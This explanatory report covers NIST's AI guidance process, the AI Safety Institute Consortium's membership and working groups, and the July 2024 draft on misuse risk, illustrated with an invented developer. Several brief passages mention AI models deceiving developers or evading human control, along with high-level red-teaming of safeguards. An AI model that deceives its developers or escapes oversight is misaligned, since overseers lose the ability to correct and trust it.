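# The US AI Safety Institute Consortium and NIST Guidance as a Channel for AI Safety Researchers

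## How NIST makes AI guidance and where outsiders can take part

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a science agency within the US Department of Commerce. It began in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and took its present name in 1988, according to *NIST*, an overview by the engineers' association IEEE. Its staff work on measurement in a broad sense, from atomic clocks to the security of government computers, and in recent years they have also written guidance on how to test artificial intelligence (AI) and manage its risks. NIST cannot make a company follow this guidance, but companies, buyers, courts and lawmakers sometimes treat it as a de facto standard.

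People outside NIST have a reason to care about how its guidance is worded. They include AI safety researchers, meaning the people and organizations whose main work is reducing severe risks from advanced AI. From 2023, NIST offered these researchers two open ways to influence its guidance. They could send written comments on drafts, and their organizations could apply to join the AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC), through which NIST brought several hundred companies, universities and nonprofits into its AI work.

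### Why NIST cannot give orders

NIST calls itself a "non-regulatory federal agency". Congress empowers regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration to write binding rules for companies and to act against those that break them. By contrast, the first function listed in the statute that NIST cites for its general authority is to help industry develop technology and improve quality.

NIST's AI mandate dates from January 2021 and is in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. Congress gave NIST's director two years to develop "a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems" with public and private organizations, and said the framework could not require particular technology products. The same section allows NIST to support research, set up test environments and sign cooperative research agreements with outsiders. It does not authorize NIST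 to inspect models, demand company records or impose fines.

NIST's AI guidance is voluntary. NIST does write a few mandatory standards, such as the Federal Information Processing Standards, which apply to the government's own computer systems, but *Documentary Standards* describes these as exceptions. More typically, NIST issues "voluntary guidance and recommendations that other organizations may choose to ...".

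### Guidance, regulations and consensus standards

A federal regulation has the force of law. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) describes the default procedure for making one, which is set by the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). The agency publishes a notice of the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It then takes public comments, typically for at least 30 days, and must review them. It publishes the final rule with a short statement of the rule's basis and purpose, along with its responses to the comments. Anyone the rule harms can generally challenge it in court, and a judge can strike it down if the agency acted arbitrarily or skipped a step that a statute required.

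In the United States, private nonprofit bodies write most technical standards, such as IEEE's standards for Wi-Fi. Under Circular A-119 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB 2016), federal agencies count such a body's work as a "voluntary consensus standard" only if its process is open to interested parties and no single interest dominates it. Participants must also have time to review drafts, access to each other's objections, and an impartial way to appeal on procedure. Consensus means general agreement, "but not necessarily unanimity".

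The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopts standards through a series of votes by its members, which are national standards bodies. A working group of experts drafts the text, and ISO then circulates a draft standard to all members for three months. The draft passes if two thirds of the committee's participating members approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. A final version may go through a further two-month ballot under the same rules. A safety researcher who wants to influence a draft can join the working group as an expert or try to persuade a national body, which collects comments in its own country before it votes.

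NIST staff write the agency's guidance, and NIST decides when to publish it. Unlike a regulation, the guidance has no legal force, and nobody votes on it as they would on a consensus standard. A researcher with a good argument therefore has to convince only a few drafters, which is much easier than winning over two thirds of the countries on a standards committee. But those drafters can also leave the argument out, and the researcher can't vote against the result.

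Private standards bodies often base consensus standards on NIST's work, so the line between those standards and NIST guidance is not sharp. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework became the basis of an international standard, and NIST now prepares "zero drafts", preliminary standards that it writes with stakeholders and gives to those bodies as a starting text. Federal policy encourages this. NIST's *Key Federal Law and Policy Documents* explains that Congress has directed federal agencies to adopt voluntary consensus standards wherever possible instead of developing their own.

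### The AI Risk Management Framework and Executive Order 14110

In January 2023, NIST released the framework that Congress had asked for, the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). It divides the work of handling AI risk into four functions. *Govern* covers an organization's policies, who is responsible for what, and how staff raise concerns. *Map* means working out where a system will be used, whom it affects and what could go wrong. *Measure* means testing for those risks and tracking them over time. *Manage* means deciding which risks to deal with first and then acting on them, if necessary by withdrawing the system. A hospital that buys a program for reading X-rays might name a doctor who is responsible for it, list the errors that would hurt patients, test the program on the hospital's own images, and stop using it for the kinds of cases where it does badly. The AI RMF lets each organization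 decide how much risk to accept, so it sets no error rate that the hospital has to meet.

NIST's later AI guidance builds on this framework, often through "profiles" that apply it to one technology or sector. The framework has also outlasted changes of government and terminology. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page updated in September 2026, still lists it, along with a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations* describes state legislatures pointing companies towards the framework, and in May 2026 Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill, *To require Federal agencies to use the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2026), that would make it mandatory within the federal government.

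Until late 2023 NIST worked on AI largely at its own pace. President Biden changed that on October 30, 2023, when he signed Executive Order 14110, a long set of instructions to federal agencies on AI. NIST (2023) listed its main assignments three days later:

- a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images;
- guidance on authenticating human-made content and watermarking AI-made content;
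- guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing what AI systems can do;
- environments in which to test them.

The order also called for guidelines on red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. The due dates for these tasks ran from June 26, 2024 to January 26, 2025, according to *AI Innovation Lab*, a set of slides by NIST's chief AI adviser (Tabassi, 2024). President Trump revoked the order six days before the last due date.

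The US AI Safety Institute (AISI) was part of NIST's response. The Biden administration announced it on November 1, 2023, at the AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom, and NIST called for consortium members the next day. By June 2024, the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, was describing three lines of work: testing the most advanced models for capabilities that could threaten national security, writing guidance on tests and safeguards, and research. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. The second change followed the executive order renaming AI "super intelligence", which Dinner (2026) reported in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*. The work is still voluntary. On its page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation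 and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, NIST still describes "voluntary agreements" with developers and helping industry develop "voluntary standards".

### From request for information to final text

NIST's work under the executive order shows how it usually develops guidance. In many cases, NIST begins with a request for information, in which it publishes questions and invites anyone to answer them before it drafts a document. It did this in December 2023 and stopped taking answers in February 2024. A researcher who responds at this stage can still argue about what the document should cover, which becomes harder once a draft exists.

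NIST next publishes an initial public draft, a complete document that people can begin to use, though NIST has not settled the wording. In April 2024 it released four such drafts for comment: the generative AI companion, a companion to its guidance on secure software, a report on synthetic content, and a plan for international work on AI standards.

Anyone can write to NIST about a draft during its comment period, and NIST decides how long that period lasts. The period for the April 2024 drafts ended that June. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which opened comments on a draft about measuring how much AI adds to what people can do, allowed 90 days, from November 24, 2026 to February 22, 2027.

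The staff then revise the draft. If the changes are large or the subject is contentious, NIST may publish a second public draft and take comments again, as AISI did in January 2025 with its guidance on the misuse of AI models. Even a "final public draft" is still a draft, and NIST has used the term for a security document while asking for comments on it.

The last step is publishing the final text, which may never happen. The APA sets no deadline for finishing guidance, so NIST can leave a document in draft indefinitely. An outside deadline helps get a document finished. The generative AI companion was due on July 26, 2024, and NIST published the final version that day. Its staff had less than eight weeks after the comment period to read the comments and settle the text. Such a short schedule probably favors comments that propose exact wording over those that ask NIST to rethink an approach.

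When an agency makes a binding rule, it "must consider and respond to significant comments", as the U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *Perez v. Mortg. Bankers Ass'n* (2015). But the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) exempts guidance documents from this procedure, as the Congressional Research Service notes. The APA does not require NIST to ask for comments on voluntary guidance or to answer the ones it gets. NIST can adopt all or part of a suggestion, or drop it without giving a reason, and the commenter cannot sue on the ground that the APA required a reply.

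NIST may choose to do more than the APA requires, because it depends on outside expertise and companies are more likely to adopt guidance they helped shape. On its list of open cybersecurity and privacy drafts, NIST (2026) tells readers that their reviews "help us to improve our standards and guidance". This only expresses goodwill, and a researcher who wants to know whether a particular comment had any effect may have to compare two versions of the document.

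### Ways in for a safety researcher

Commenting is the easiest way to take part because it requires no membership and one person can do it in a few days. The drawback is that commenters usually see the text only after NIST has decided on its structure.

At a workshop in late 2023, Tabassi and Taylor presented the consortium as a place for working groups, shared guidance and draft standards (*A USAISI Workshop*). Members could therefore expect to discuss a subject with NIST staff before a public draft appeared. NIST opened membership to organizations that could contribute resources such as expertise, data or models, and required every member to sign the same cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). Researchers without an organization had no obvious way to join.

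A researcher could also take a job at the institute, though posts are limited. Kelly's slides of June 2024 describe a team "drawn from frontier labs, academia, and government", with offices in San Francisco and Washington. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, had become the institute's head of AI safety that April. Some outsiders worked with NIST on looser terms. Tabassi lists Rumman Chowdhury and Patrick Hall as "associates" on a project team made up mainly of federal employees. Insiders can help write the first draft of guidance, which commenters cannot, but they give up much of their freedom to criticize it and must work under the priorities of the administration in office.

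How much a researcher can achieve by any of these routes depends on the answers to four questions, which apply to a consortium as much as to a draft:

1. **Who could take part?** An open comment round and a members-only working group admit different people, and the terms of entry can change.
2. **What could they change?** NIST may ask for views on a whole approach or only on the details of a text whose scope it has already fixed.
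3. **Was the text finished?** Companies and lawmakers can cite a draft, but NIST can still rewrite or abandon it.
4. **Did anyone have to follow it?** NIST cannot compel a company, so any duty has to come from somewhere else, such as a statute, a contract or a company's own promise.

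## The consortium of 2024: members, contract and working groups

NIST opened the consortium to applicants on November 2, 2023, with a two-page notice in the Federal Register, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023). The notice listed nine areas of work, many taken from Executive Order 14110. They included red-teaming methods and the study of how people make sense of AI.

At a workshop for potential applicants that November, Tabassi and Taylor pointed to four consortia that NIST had already run, all in the life sciences. One is Genome in a Bottle, whose members have characterized a few human genomes so thoroughly that a laboratory can sequence the same DNA and count the mistakes its machine makes. NIST wanted a "new measurement science" for AI too, but while biologists agree on what a correct DNA sequence is, nobody had an agreed way to measure how dangerous a language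 model is.

Tabassi and Taylor described these consortia as partnerships on "pre-competitive challenges", meaning shared problems that rival companies can work on together without giving away their products. So from the start, NIST's model for AISIC was a body with many member companies.

### Getting in

Applicants first sent a letter of interest, which had to give a contact, the role the organization wanted to play, the expertise it would bring, and any products, data or other technical capabilities it would use. NIST's list of useful expertise included psychometrics, economic analysis and workforce skills as well as AI safety and red-teaming, so a research group with no models or data of its own could apply based on its staff's expertise. NIST warned that it would not treat anything in the letters as proprietary.

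In its press release, NIST asked for letters by December 2, 2023, but in a Federal Register notice published the same day as the release, it promised to accept them "on an ongoing basis". It eventually accepted letters until January 15, 2024 and received over 600, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023).

NIST committed to selecting from the complete letters on a first come, first served basis, with no promise to rank applicants by merit or to balance companies against nonprofits. This probably helped organizations with staff who monitor the Federal Register. A small research group that heard about the consortium over Christmas could still apply, but NIST would consider it after everyone who had written in November.

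When the Commerce Department announced the consortium on February 8, 2024, NIST put the membership at more than 200. Tabassi put it at more than 280 that June, and by December it was more than 290, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* (2024). NIST took no new letters during this time, so the growth came from organizations that had already applied. At the end of the year, fewer than half of the applicants were members.

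A safety organization that missed the call, or that didn't exist yet in January 2024, had to wait more than two years for another chance. In December 2024 NIST expected to take applications again in 2025, but it didn't do so until May 2026, when it relaunched the consortium under a new name.

### What members signed

Successful applicants signed a CRADA, a type of contract that Congress created in the 1980s so that federal laboratories could do research with outsiders. Under 15 U.S.C. 3710a, the statute that NIST cites for it, a laboratory can contribute staff, equipment, facilities and intellectual property, but it can't give its partners money. The partners can contribute all of these and money too.

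Each member paid NIST $1,000 a year, VentureBeat reported at the launch. That is trivial for Google and affordable for most nonprofits. Staff time was potentially a much larger expense. A nonprofit might let a researcher spend one day a week on a working group, and NIST could not pay for that time.

The statute also bars NIST from disclosing trade secrets or confidential business information that it gets from a partner. NIST can withhold results of the joint work from public records requests for up to five years if they would have counted as confidential had a company produced them. These rules make it easier for an AI developer to show NIST how it tests a model, but harder for outsiders to find out what a consortium did.

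The patent terms make sense for a company developing a new sensor, but they do little for someone who wants to change a paragraph of guidance. Under the statute, a partner can keep the rights to inventions made solely by its own employees, and the government normally gets a free license to use them.

That person would want a say over the text, but NIST offered no formal one. It told applicants that it "cannot guarantee that all submissions will be utilized", and the notice gave members no vote on what NIST published. The agreement was the same for every member, so Microsoft had no more formal power over a document than a civil rights group did. NIST changed some of the agreement's wording in 2025.

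NIST made one exception to the common contract for organizations legally barred from signing CRADAs, which it could choose to admit under a separate agreement.

### Who joined

The launch list that NIST published contains 224 organizations, not counting a duplicate entry for the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. Sorting them takes some judgment, but the breakdown is roughly as follows:

| Type of member | Number | Share |
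|---|---|---|
| Companies | 117 | 52% |
| Nonprofits, including trade and professional bodies | 66 | 29% |
| Universities and university units | 38 | 17% |
| Government bodies | 3 | 1% |

Most of the leading American AI developers were members, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, though Elon Musk's xAI was not. Many of the other companies mainly use AI or advise people who do. They include banks, accounting firms, defense contractors, the oil company BP and the seed company Beck's Superior Hybrids.

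The nonprofit share makes the consortium look more independent of business than it was. At least seven of the 66 nonprofits represent companies: the Bank Policy Institute, BSA | The Software Alliance, the Frontier Model Forum, the Information Technology Industry Council, the Institute of International Finance, the National Retail Federation and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA). Counting them with the companies raises the business share to about 55%. The developers Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were in effect represented twice, because they founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 and were also members in their own right.

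Seven members were organizations whose main work is AI safety:

- Apollo Research and METR, which test advanced models for dangerous capabilities and behavior;
- Redwood Research and FAR AI, which do technical research on making models safe to use;
- the Center for AI Safety, which combines research with public advocacy;
- the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which studies policy;
- SaferAI, which works on risk management for AI developers.

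Together they made up about 3% of the membership. Safety researchers were still a small minority under a looser definition that includes SecureBio and Gryphon Scientific, which worked on biological threats, and think tanks with large AI programs, such as RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

The launch list did not include the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Crouse (2024), in *NIST Establishes AI Safety Consortium*, called this "an interesting omission". The list alone doesn't show whether NIST had turned the institute down, had not finished with its application, or had never received one. The institute joined at some point, because it is on the member list that NIST updated in October 2026.

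The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organizations in the field, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, are on neither list. Both could still send NIST written comments.

### The five working groups

At the November 2023 workshop, NIST proposed four working groups, on generative AI, synthetic content (such as deepfakes), the evaluation of AI capabilities, and "society and technology". By June 2024 there were five. Red-teaming, which NIST had first placed under evaluation, now had its own group. NIST had also added a group on safety and security, and there was no longer a group on society and technology.

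The new lineup of working groups closely followed the executive order. Tabassi's slides describe the groups as a way to "sustain, scale, and implement" parts of the order, and each group's subject corresponds to something NIST had to deliver in the summer of 2024. The White House had largely chosen the subjects, though members could offer ideas within them.

| Working group | Related task under the executive order | Related work that members presented in December 2024 |
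|---|---|---|
| Risk management for generative AI | Companion to the AI RMF, due July 26 | A template for voluntary reports on risk management |
| Synthetic content | Report on authenticating content, due June 26 | None in NIST's account |
| Capability evaluations | Start of an initiative on evaluation guidance and benchmarks, due July 26 | Ways to evaluate chemical and biological misuse risk |
| Red-teaming | Red-teaming guidelines, due July 26 | None in NIST's account |
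| Safety and security | Guidance on secure software for generative AI and dual-use models, due July 26 | Safeguards against deliberate misuse |

The right-hand column matches the work to the groups by subject, because NIST did not credit any of it to particular groups. Kamie Roberts, who managed NIST's work on the executive order, and Reva Schwartz, a NIST scientist who studied bias in AI, presented the original plan for the groups. But NIST did not name a leader for any group in the workshop slides or in Tabassi's June slides.

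Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, spoke to Federal News Network in early 2024 on behalf of one consortium member, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. She said the consortium was "just starting up" and she thought most of the work would take place on Slack, a messaging service. Endsley had spent about 35 years studying how people perform when they rely on automation. She described how a system that only makes recommendations can still lead people into mistakes they would not have made alone. This would have fitted naturally into a group on society and technology, but the consortium had no such group, so her society had to raise these points in groups that NIST had set up for other purposes.

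An organization could join as many groups as it could staff. White, Malaika and colleagues, writing on behalf of the LF AI & Data Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation that supports open-source AI, reported that it had people in all five. A small safety nonprofit with few researchers would probably have had to pick one or two groups and risk missing important discussions in the others.

No safety researcher seems to have published a first-hand account of working in these groups, although seven safety organizations were members from the start and most of them publish a great deal. Endsley and White et al. come closest to an inside account, but they were writing or speaking near the beginning, mainly about what they expected to happen.

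#### Did members shape the generative AI guidance?

The finished text most likely to show the consortium's influence is NIST AI 600-1, the generative AI companion to the AI RMF. SIIA (2024) told NIST that, as a consortium member, it was "pleased to participate in the development" of this document. So at least one member saw the companion as partly the consortium's work.

There was little time for this before the first draft. The consortium's work began in January 2024, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, and NIST released the draft in April. Members who joined in February did so after NIST had already discussed the subject for months in a separate public working group on generative AI, which it had started in June 2023.

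SIIA made its remark in written comments on the public draft, which it sent in June through the channel open to everyone. Evidently it didn't consider membership a substitute for commenting. Because members could also comment publicly, the consortium's influence is difficult to isolate. If a member's suggestion appeared in the final text, it could have come from a working group, the member's written comments, or an outsider with the same idea.

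### The plenary of December 2024

Members first met in person in December 2024, at the University of Maryland, ten months after the launch. NIST reported on three pieces of work that members presented there.

One was a voluntary reporting template to go with the generative AI companion. The companion describes risks, such as false answers that a model states with confidence, and suggests actions against them. The template would give organizations a common way to report which actions they had taken and what they had found. A hospital choosing between two AI suppliers could then compare their answers to the same questions. Both the reports and the guidance were optional, but the hospital could still insist on seeing a report before it signed a contract.

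Members also presented work on evaluating whether foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most chatbots, could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. NIST grouped the lessons under three headings:

- *Capability assessment* means finding out what a model can do, such as whether it can spot the error in a failed laboratory procedure.
- *Threat modeling* means working out who might try to cause harm, how they would go about it, and where they would need help.
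- *Evaluation methodology* concerns the design of the tests themselves. A model might do well on a written biology exam, for instance, and still be of little use to a beginner at a lab bench.

The work depends on people who rarely share an employer. AI companies know their models, biosecurity specialists know which steps in making a weapon are hard, and government scientists may know about threats that the other two groups can't see. A consortium is a reasonable way to get them talking. In 2026, NIST was restarting a chemical and biological security group from the original consortium.

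The remaining presentation covered safeguards against deliberate misuse, particularly of models that a company hosts and offers as a service. The company can watch for suspicious requests, block them and close accounts, which it can't do once anyone can download the model. Members assessed what makes these safeguards difficult and what to do next. AISI was working on the same problem in its draft guidance on misuse risk, NIST AI 800-1, and issued a second version a month after the plenary. The discussion may have influenced that version, but NIST did not connect the two in its report on the meeting.

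In that report NIST called the results "key findings", "key takeaways" and "assessments", and did not mention a finished document. This was respectable progress for volunteers in their first year, but as of December 2024 companies and lawmakers had little from the consortium itself that they could cite or adopt. About six weeks later, President Trump revoked the executive order around which NIST had built the working groups.

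### Complaints about money, pace and industry influence

The AI Safety Institute's funding was in doubt from the beginning. Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence, told VentureBeat that the institute was "an unfunded mandate via the executive order". President Biden had given NIST the work, but Congress had not funded it. In January 2024 a bipartisan group of senators asked for $10 million to help set up the institute, and a month later it was unclear whether the money would come. For comparison, NIST's whole budget was a little over $1.6 billion.

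Chowdhury's organization was a consortium member, so she was in a good position to judge. But her complaint was about the institute, and more money for it would have helped the consortium only indirectly. NIST could have hired more people to run the working groups and read members' submissions, but it could not have used the CRADA to pay members for their time. So a nonprofit with three researchers would still have been competing with companies that had entire policy departments.

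The criticism that the consortium was slow is harder to support. Its groups had been working online since early in the year, although ten months was a long time to wait for a first meeting in person. NIST also finished the generative AI companion on time, and international standards usually take years. The consortium looks slow mainly in comparison with AI development, since developers had released several new generations of models by the time of the plenary.

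A stronger complaint is that outsiders could not tell what the consortium was doing. In 2023 NIST promised that its work would be "open and transparent", though at the workshop the same month Tabassi and Taylor promised openness only "where possible". According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, published at the 2026 relaunch, the consortium's activities had been unclear since its founding because NIST had not published any records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments.

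This is slightly overstated, since NIST had published its account of the plenary, but anyone who wanted more detail had to ask for it. In April 2024 the journalist Feathers filed a Freedom of Information Act request, *AISIC meeting minutes and agendas* (Feathers, 2024), for the agendas and minutes of every consortium meeting, including working group meetings. NIST sent him some documents in an interim response. Most researchers won't file a records request to find out whether a discussion is relevant to them, and NIST could have made this unnecessary by posting routine minutes.

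Secrecy also makes it hard to judge the claims of the consortium's defenders. On the day it was launched, NIST called it the "largest collection of test and evaluation teams established to date", before those teams had done anything together. The same day, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Joins USAISI Consortium as a Founding Member* described it as having "a critical role" in bringing the field together. The Federation of American Scientists, another member, argued more specifically, in material accompanying a letter to congressional leaders, that many businesses that use AI can't afford to develop their own tests, and that NIST works with the private sector on AI mainly through the consortium. This is a good argument for having a consortium, but examples of tests that such businesses had adopted would be needed to show that this one was working.

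Companies and their trade associations held more than half the places in the consortium, which suggests industry dominance but doesn't prove it. Members did not vote, so a majority could not overrule the rest. Influence in a body like this comes from attending meetings, knowing the subject and sending the drafters text they can use. Large companies have an advantage because they can spare the staff, but a safety organization with expertise in testing models could still have had more effect than fifty banks and retailers that mostly listened.

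The topics at the plenary give some support to this more hopeful view. Two of the three presentations were about deliberate misuse of AI, including for chemical and biological harm, which is a central concern of safety researchers and an awkward one for companies selling the models. If industry controlled the agenda, it did not keep dangerous capabilities off it. However, misuse was the severe risk that NIST was ready to write guidance about in 2024, and its account of the meeting contains nothing about models that deceive their developers or pursue aims of their own, even though two members, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, specialize in that problem.

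## The first draft on misuse risk: what NIST asked of developers in July 2024

On July 26, 2024, NIST released the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1) as an initial public draft. NIST's announcement that day, *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*, called the draft's contents "voluntary best practices" and invited comments until September 9.

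Executive Order 14110 set a July 26 deadline for NIST's red-teaming guidelines, and the AI Safety Institute (AISI) cited that part of the order as its authority for the draft.

### Which models and which harms

AISI also took its definition of a dual-use foundation model from the order, which is in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). A model counts if it meets all of these conditions:

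- Its developer trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting parts of the data and needs no human labels.
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
- People can use it in a wide range of contexts.
- It performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

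The order gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make or use weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

A model's safeguards don't affect whether it meets the definition, so a chatbot that refuses every question about weapons still qualifies if it could answer well with the refusals removed. The definition covers only large models, so a small model that a laboratory trained only on biological data falls outside the draft, however dangerous it is. AISI acknowledged in a footnote that people can also misuse smaller models, such as some image generators.

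The harms in the draft range from new biological weapons to sexual images of children and of real adults who did not consent. In a footnote, AISI excluded accidental harms to public safety. It also excluded bias, discrimination and hallucination, and pointed readers to other guidance on these, including the AI RMF and its generative AI companion.

This doesn't fit the definition well. Many safety researchers worry that a model might evade human control on its own initiative, and the order's third example is broad enough to include that. But AISI's introduction listed the danger as models that "aid deception and obfuscation", which implies that a person is doing the deceiving. A model could therefore count as dual-use because it might escape oversight, even though the draft contains no practice written for that problem.

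AISI did not explain why it limited the draft to misuse. One likely reason is that the government already knew something about misuse. In CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), an interview held five days after the release, AISI's director, Elizabeth Kelly, said the institute could draw on defense and intelligence agencies for cyberattacks and on other departments for biological risks. It is also easier to profile a person with a motive and a budget than a model that pursues aims its developer never intended.

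MIRI's *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) raised the need for later guidance on accidents and misalignment. More than two years later, NIST and two security agencies, NSA and CISA, issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions".

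### How the parts fit together

The draft has seven objectives and 21 practices for reaching them. For each practice, AISI recommends ways to do it well and lists documentation that a developer could share with the public or with selected outsiders. A developer can use a different practice if it explains why the alternative works at least as well.

The objectives build on each other. A developer describes who might misuse its next model, predicts whether the model would help them, and decides how much risk it will accept. It then secures the model, tests it, adds safeguards, chooses how to release it, and monitors it for misuse.

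Larkfield, a company invented for this example, sells a chatbot that runs on its model Lark 2 and is planning a more capable model, Lark 3. Its staff worry that Lark 3 could help a novice carry out a dangerous biological protocol (a written laboratory procedure) that normally takes training. Larkfield's numbers below are also invented.

### Objective 1: anticipate misuse

The developer first writes *threat profiles*. Each profile names a capability, a person or group who might exploit it, and the harmful task they would attempt. AISI suggested asking outside experts to look for gaps in the list, possibly by letting them experiment with a model.

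For each profile, the developer then estimates how much the model would help an attacker beyond the tools they already have, how often people would try such an attack, and whether something outside the model would stop them anyway. Before building the model, the developer also predicts what it will be able to do by comparing it with similar models that have already been tested.

The documentation lists the profiles, explains how the developer chose them, and includes an impact assessment for each. It also records the capability forecasts alongside later measurements, so an outsider can check how accurate the developer's forecasts are.

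Larkfield's profile describes a person with a modest budget and no laboratory training. Larkfield's biologists think such people mostly fail because they can't work out what went wrong in an experiment, so Larkfield tracks its models' troubleshooting ability. Lark 2 scores 40% on a troubleshooting test where experts average 60%. Larkfield predicts that Lark 3 will score between 50% and 75%. Because this range includes the expert average, Larkfield follows AISI's advice for uncertain forecasts and schedules tests at intervals during training.

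### Objective 2: plan, and set a limit

Developers next set a risk threshold for each threat profile. AISI asked them to consider how far the model would cut the cost of the harmful task, how many more people could do it, and how much more damage they could do. It also asked developers to consider their legal duties and weigh the model's benefits against the risk.

AISI gave no number, minimum or example threshold. It also recommended adjusting thresholds over time, including when the expected benefits rise. A company could therefore accept more risk from a model because it now expected greater benefits.

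The other practice is to write a roadmap, with dates, of the security and safeguards the developer will need. The roadmap also covers what the developer will do if the model becomes dangerous before these are ready. The roadmap and the thresholds are the documentation for this objective.

Larkfield decides it will not release a system that lets novices complete a harmless stand-in protocol more than twice as often as novices who have only the internet. It plans in its roadmap to have filters for dangerous biology requests in place before release, and to delay release if they aren't ready. A competitor that set its limit at five times would be following the draft just as closely.

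### Objective 3: prevent theft

The draft covers model theft before testing because many safeguards, such as filters, run on the developer's servers. Someone who steals the model's weights, the parameters learned in training, gets the model without those safeguards.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommended that developers assess each group that might try to steal a model, including employees, and hire people to attempt break-ins. It said security should be stronger for more dangerous models. It also asked developers to document their risk assessments and the evidence they collected on theft, and to summarize their security measures.

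Under this objective, a developer should assess the risk of a more dangerous model before building it, by combining the model's predicted capabilities with the probability that someone will steal it. If the risk exceeds the developer's threshold, the developer should "adjust or halt further development" until the risk is under control. The rule is demanding because it applies before there is anything to release, but the developer estimates the probability and sets the threshold itself.

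The novice in Larkfield's profile could not break into its servers, but a criminal group might, or an angry employee could post the weights online for the novice to download. Larkfield finds that 40 employees can copy the weights. It cuts the number to six, pays a security firm to attack its systems, and starts training two months late.

### Objective 4: measure the risk

A developer can argue that a model is safe either because it is too weak to help an attacker or because safeguards would stop the attacker. AISI proposed different tests for these two arguments.

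#### Is the model capable enough to help?

The test that takes the least effort is to compare the new model with a *proxy model*, an existing model whose misuse risks are known. If the two perform similarly across a broad range of evaluations, the developer may be able to rely on the proxy's results. AISI didn't say how similar they had to be. If the comparison is inconclusive, or suggests that the new model may pose significant risk, the developer should test the new model's dangerous capabilities separately.

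The same logic applies to low-effort automated tests. They can show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, but a worrying or unclear result calls for a more resource-intensive test. AISI did not treat a worrying result as proof of danger, because a model that does well on an easy benchmark may do badly under realistic conditions.

The draft also warned that testers may underestimate a model, because attackers may connect it to other tools and put more effort into it than the testers did. Test questions that also appear in the training data can instead inflate a model's scores, because it may have memorized the answers.

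Larkfield uses Lark 2 as its proxy model. Lark 3 is only slightly better at most things, but it scores 70% on troubleshooting, so Larkfield can't rely on the old results. It recruits 60 volunteers with no laboratory training to attempt the harmless protocol under supervision. Thirty use a version of Lark 3 without refusals, and nine of them succeed. The other 30 have only the internet, and four of them succeed.

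That is 2.25 times as many, which is over Larkfield's limit. The evidence is weak, because if Lark 3 made no difference, roughly one trial in ten would still show a gap this large in its favor. AISI recommended more caution where a risk is less certain, but it did not say how sure developers had to be. Larkfield decides to treat the limit as crossed, so it now has to rely on safeguards.

#### Could an attacker get past the safeguards?

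To justify a claim that an attacker is unlikely to succeed, the developer should check that an "adequately resourced" red team cannot misuse the model or complete a related stand-in task. AISI wanted outside experts with no incentive to go easy on the developer. If the team has less time or skill than a real attacker, the developer should account for the difference, perhaps by giving the team an easier task or more access.

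This test puts the burden of proof on the developer and is more specific than most of the draft. AISI did not set a budget or number of hours, but a developer is not entirely free to choose them, because it has to compare the team with the attacker in its own threat profile.

The documentation for the capability tests includes the tasks, how they relate to the real danger, and the methods in enough detail for someone else to repeat them. The documentation for the red team covers its goal, members, resources, strategies and results.

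Larkfield sets its filters to treat the harmless protocol as forbidden and gives an outside team 200 hours to get help with it. The team succeeds after 60 hours.

### Objective 5: decide whether to release

Under this objective, a developer widens access to a model only when the misuse risk is "adequately managed", meaning at least within the developer's own tolerance. It assesses each form of release separately. A developer keeps the most control over a model it hosts itself. Customers allowed to fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own data, may weaken its refusals. Publishing the weights gives up most of the developer's control. AISI told developers to weigh the risks of publishing weights against the benefits for innovation and research, but didn't oppose the practice.

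The draft said that safeguards should be proportionate to the risk, and that developers should have reliable evidence that they work before depending on them. In an appendix, AISI listed options such as removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse, blocking suspicious requests and limiting who gets access. The last option was to not develop the model. Data filtering, post-training techniques, monitoring and access control are all still among the current practices in GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from August 2026.

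The developer then decides whether to proceed with, change, delay or cancel the release. AISI advised leaving a margin of safety because attackers keep learning after a release. The developer documents the access, risks and safeguards for each form of release, the results of its safeguard tests, and why it concluded that the risk was within its thresholds.

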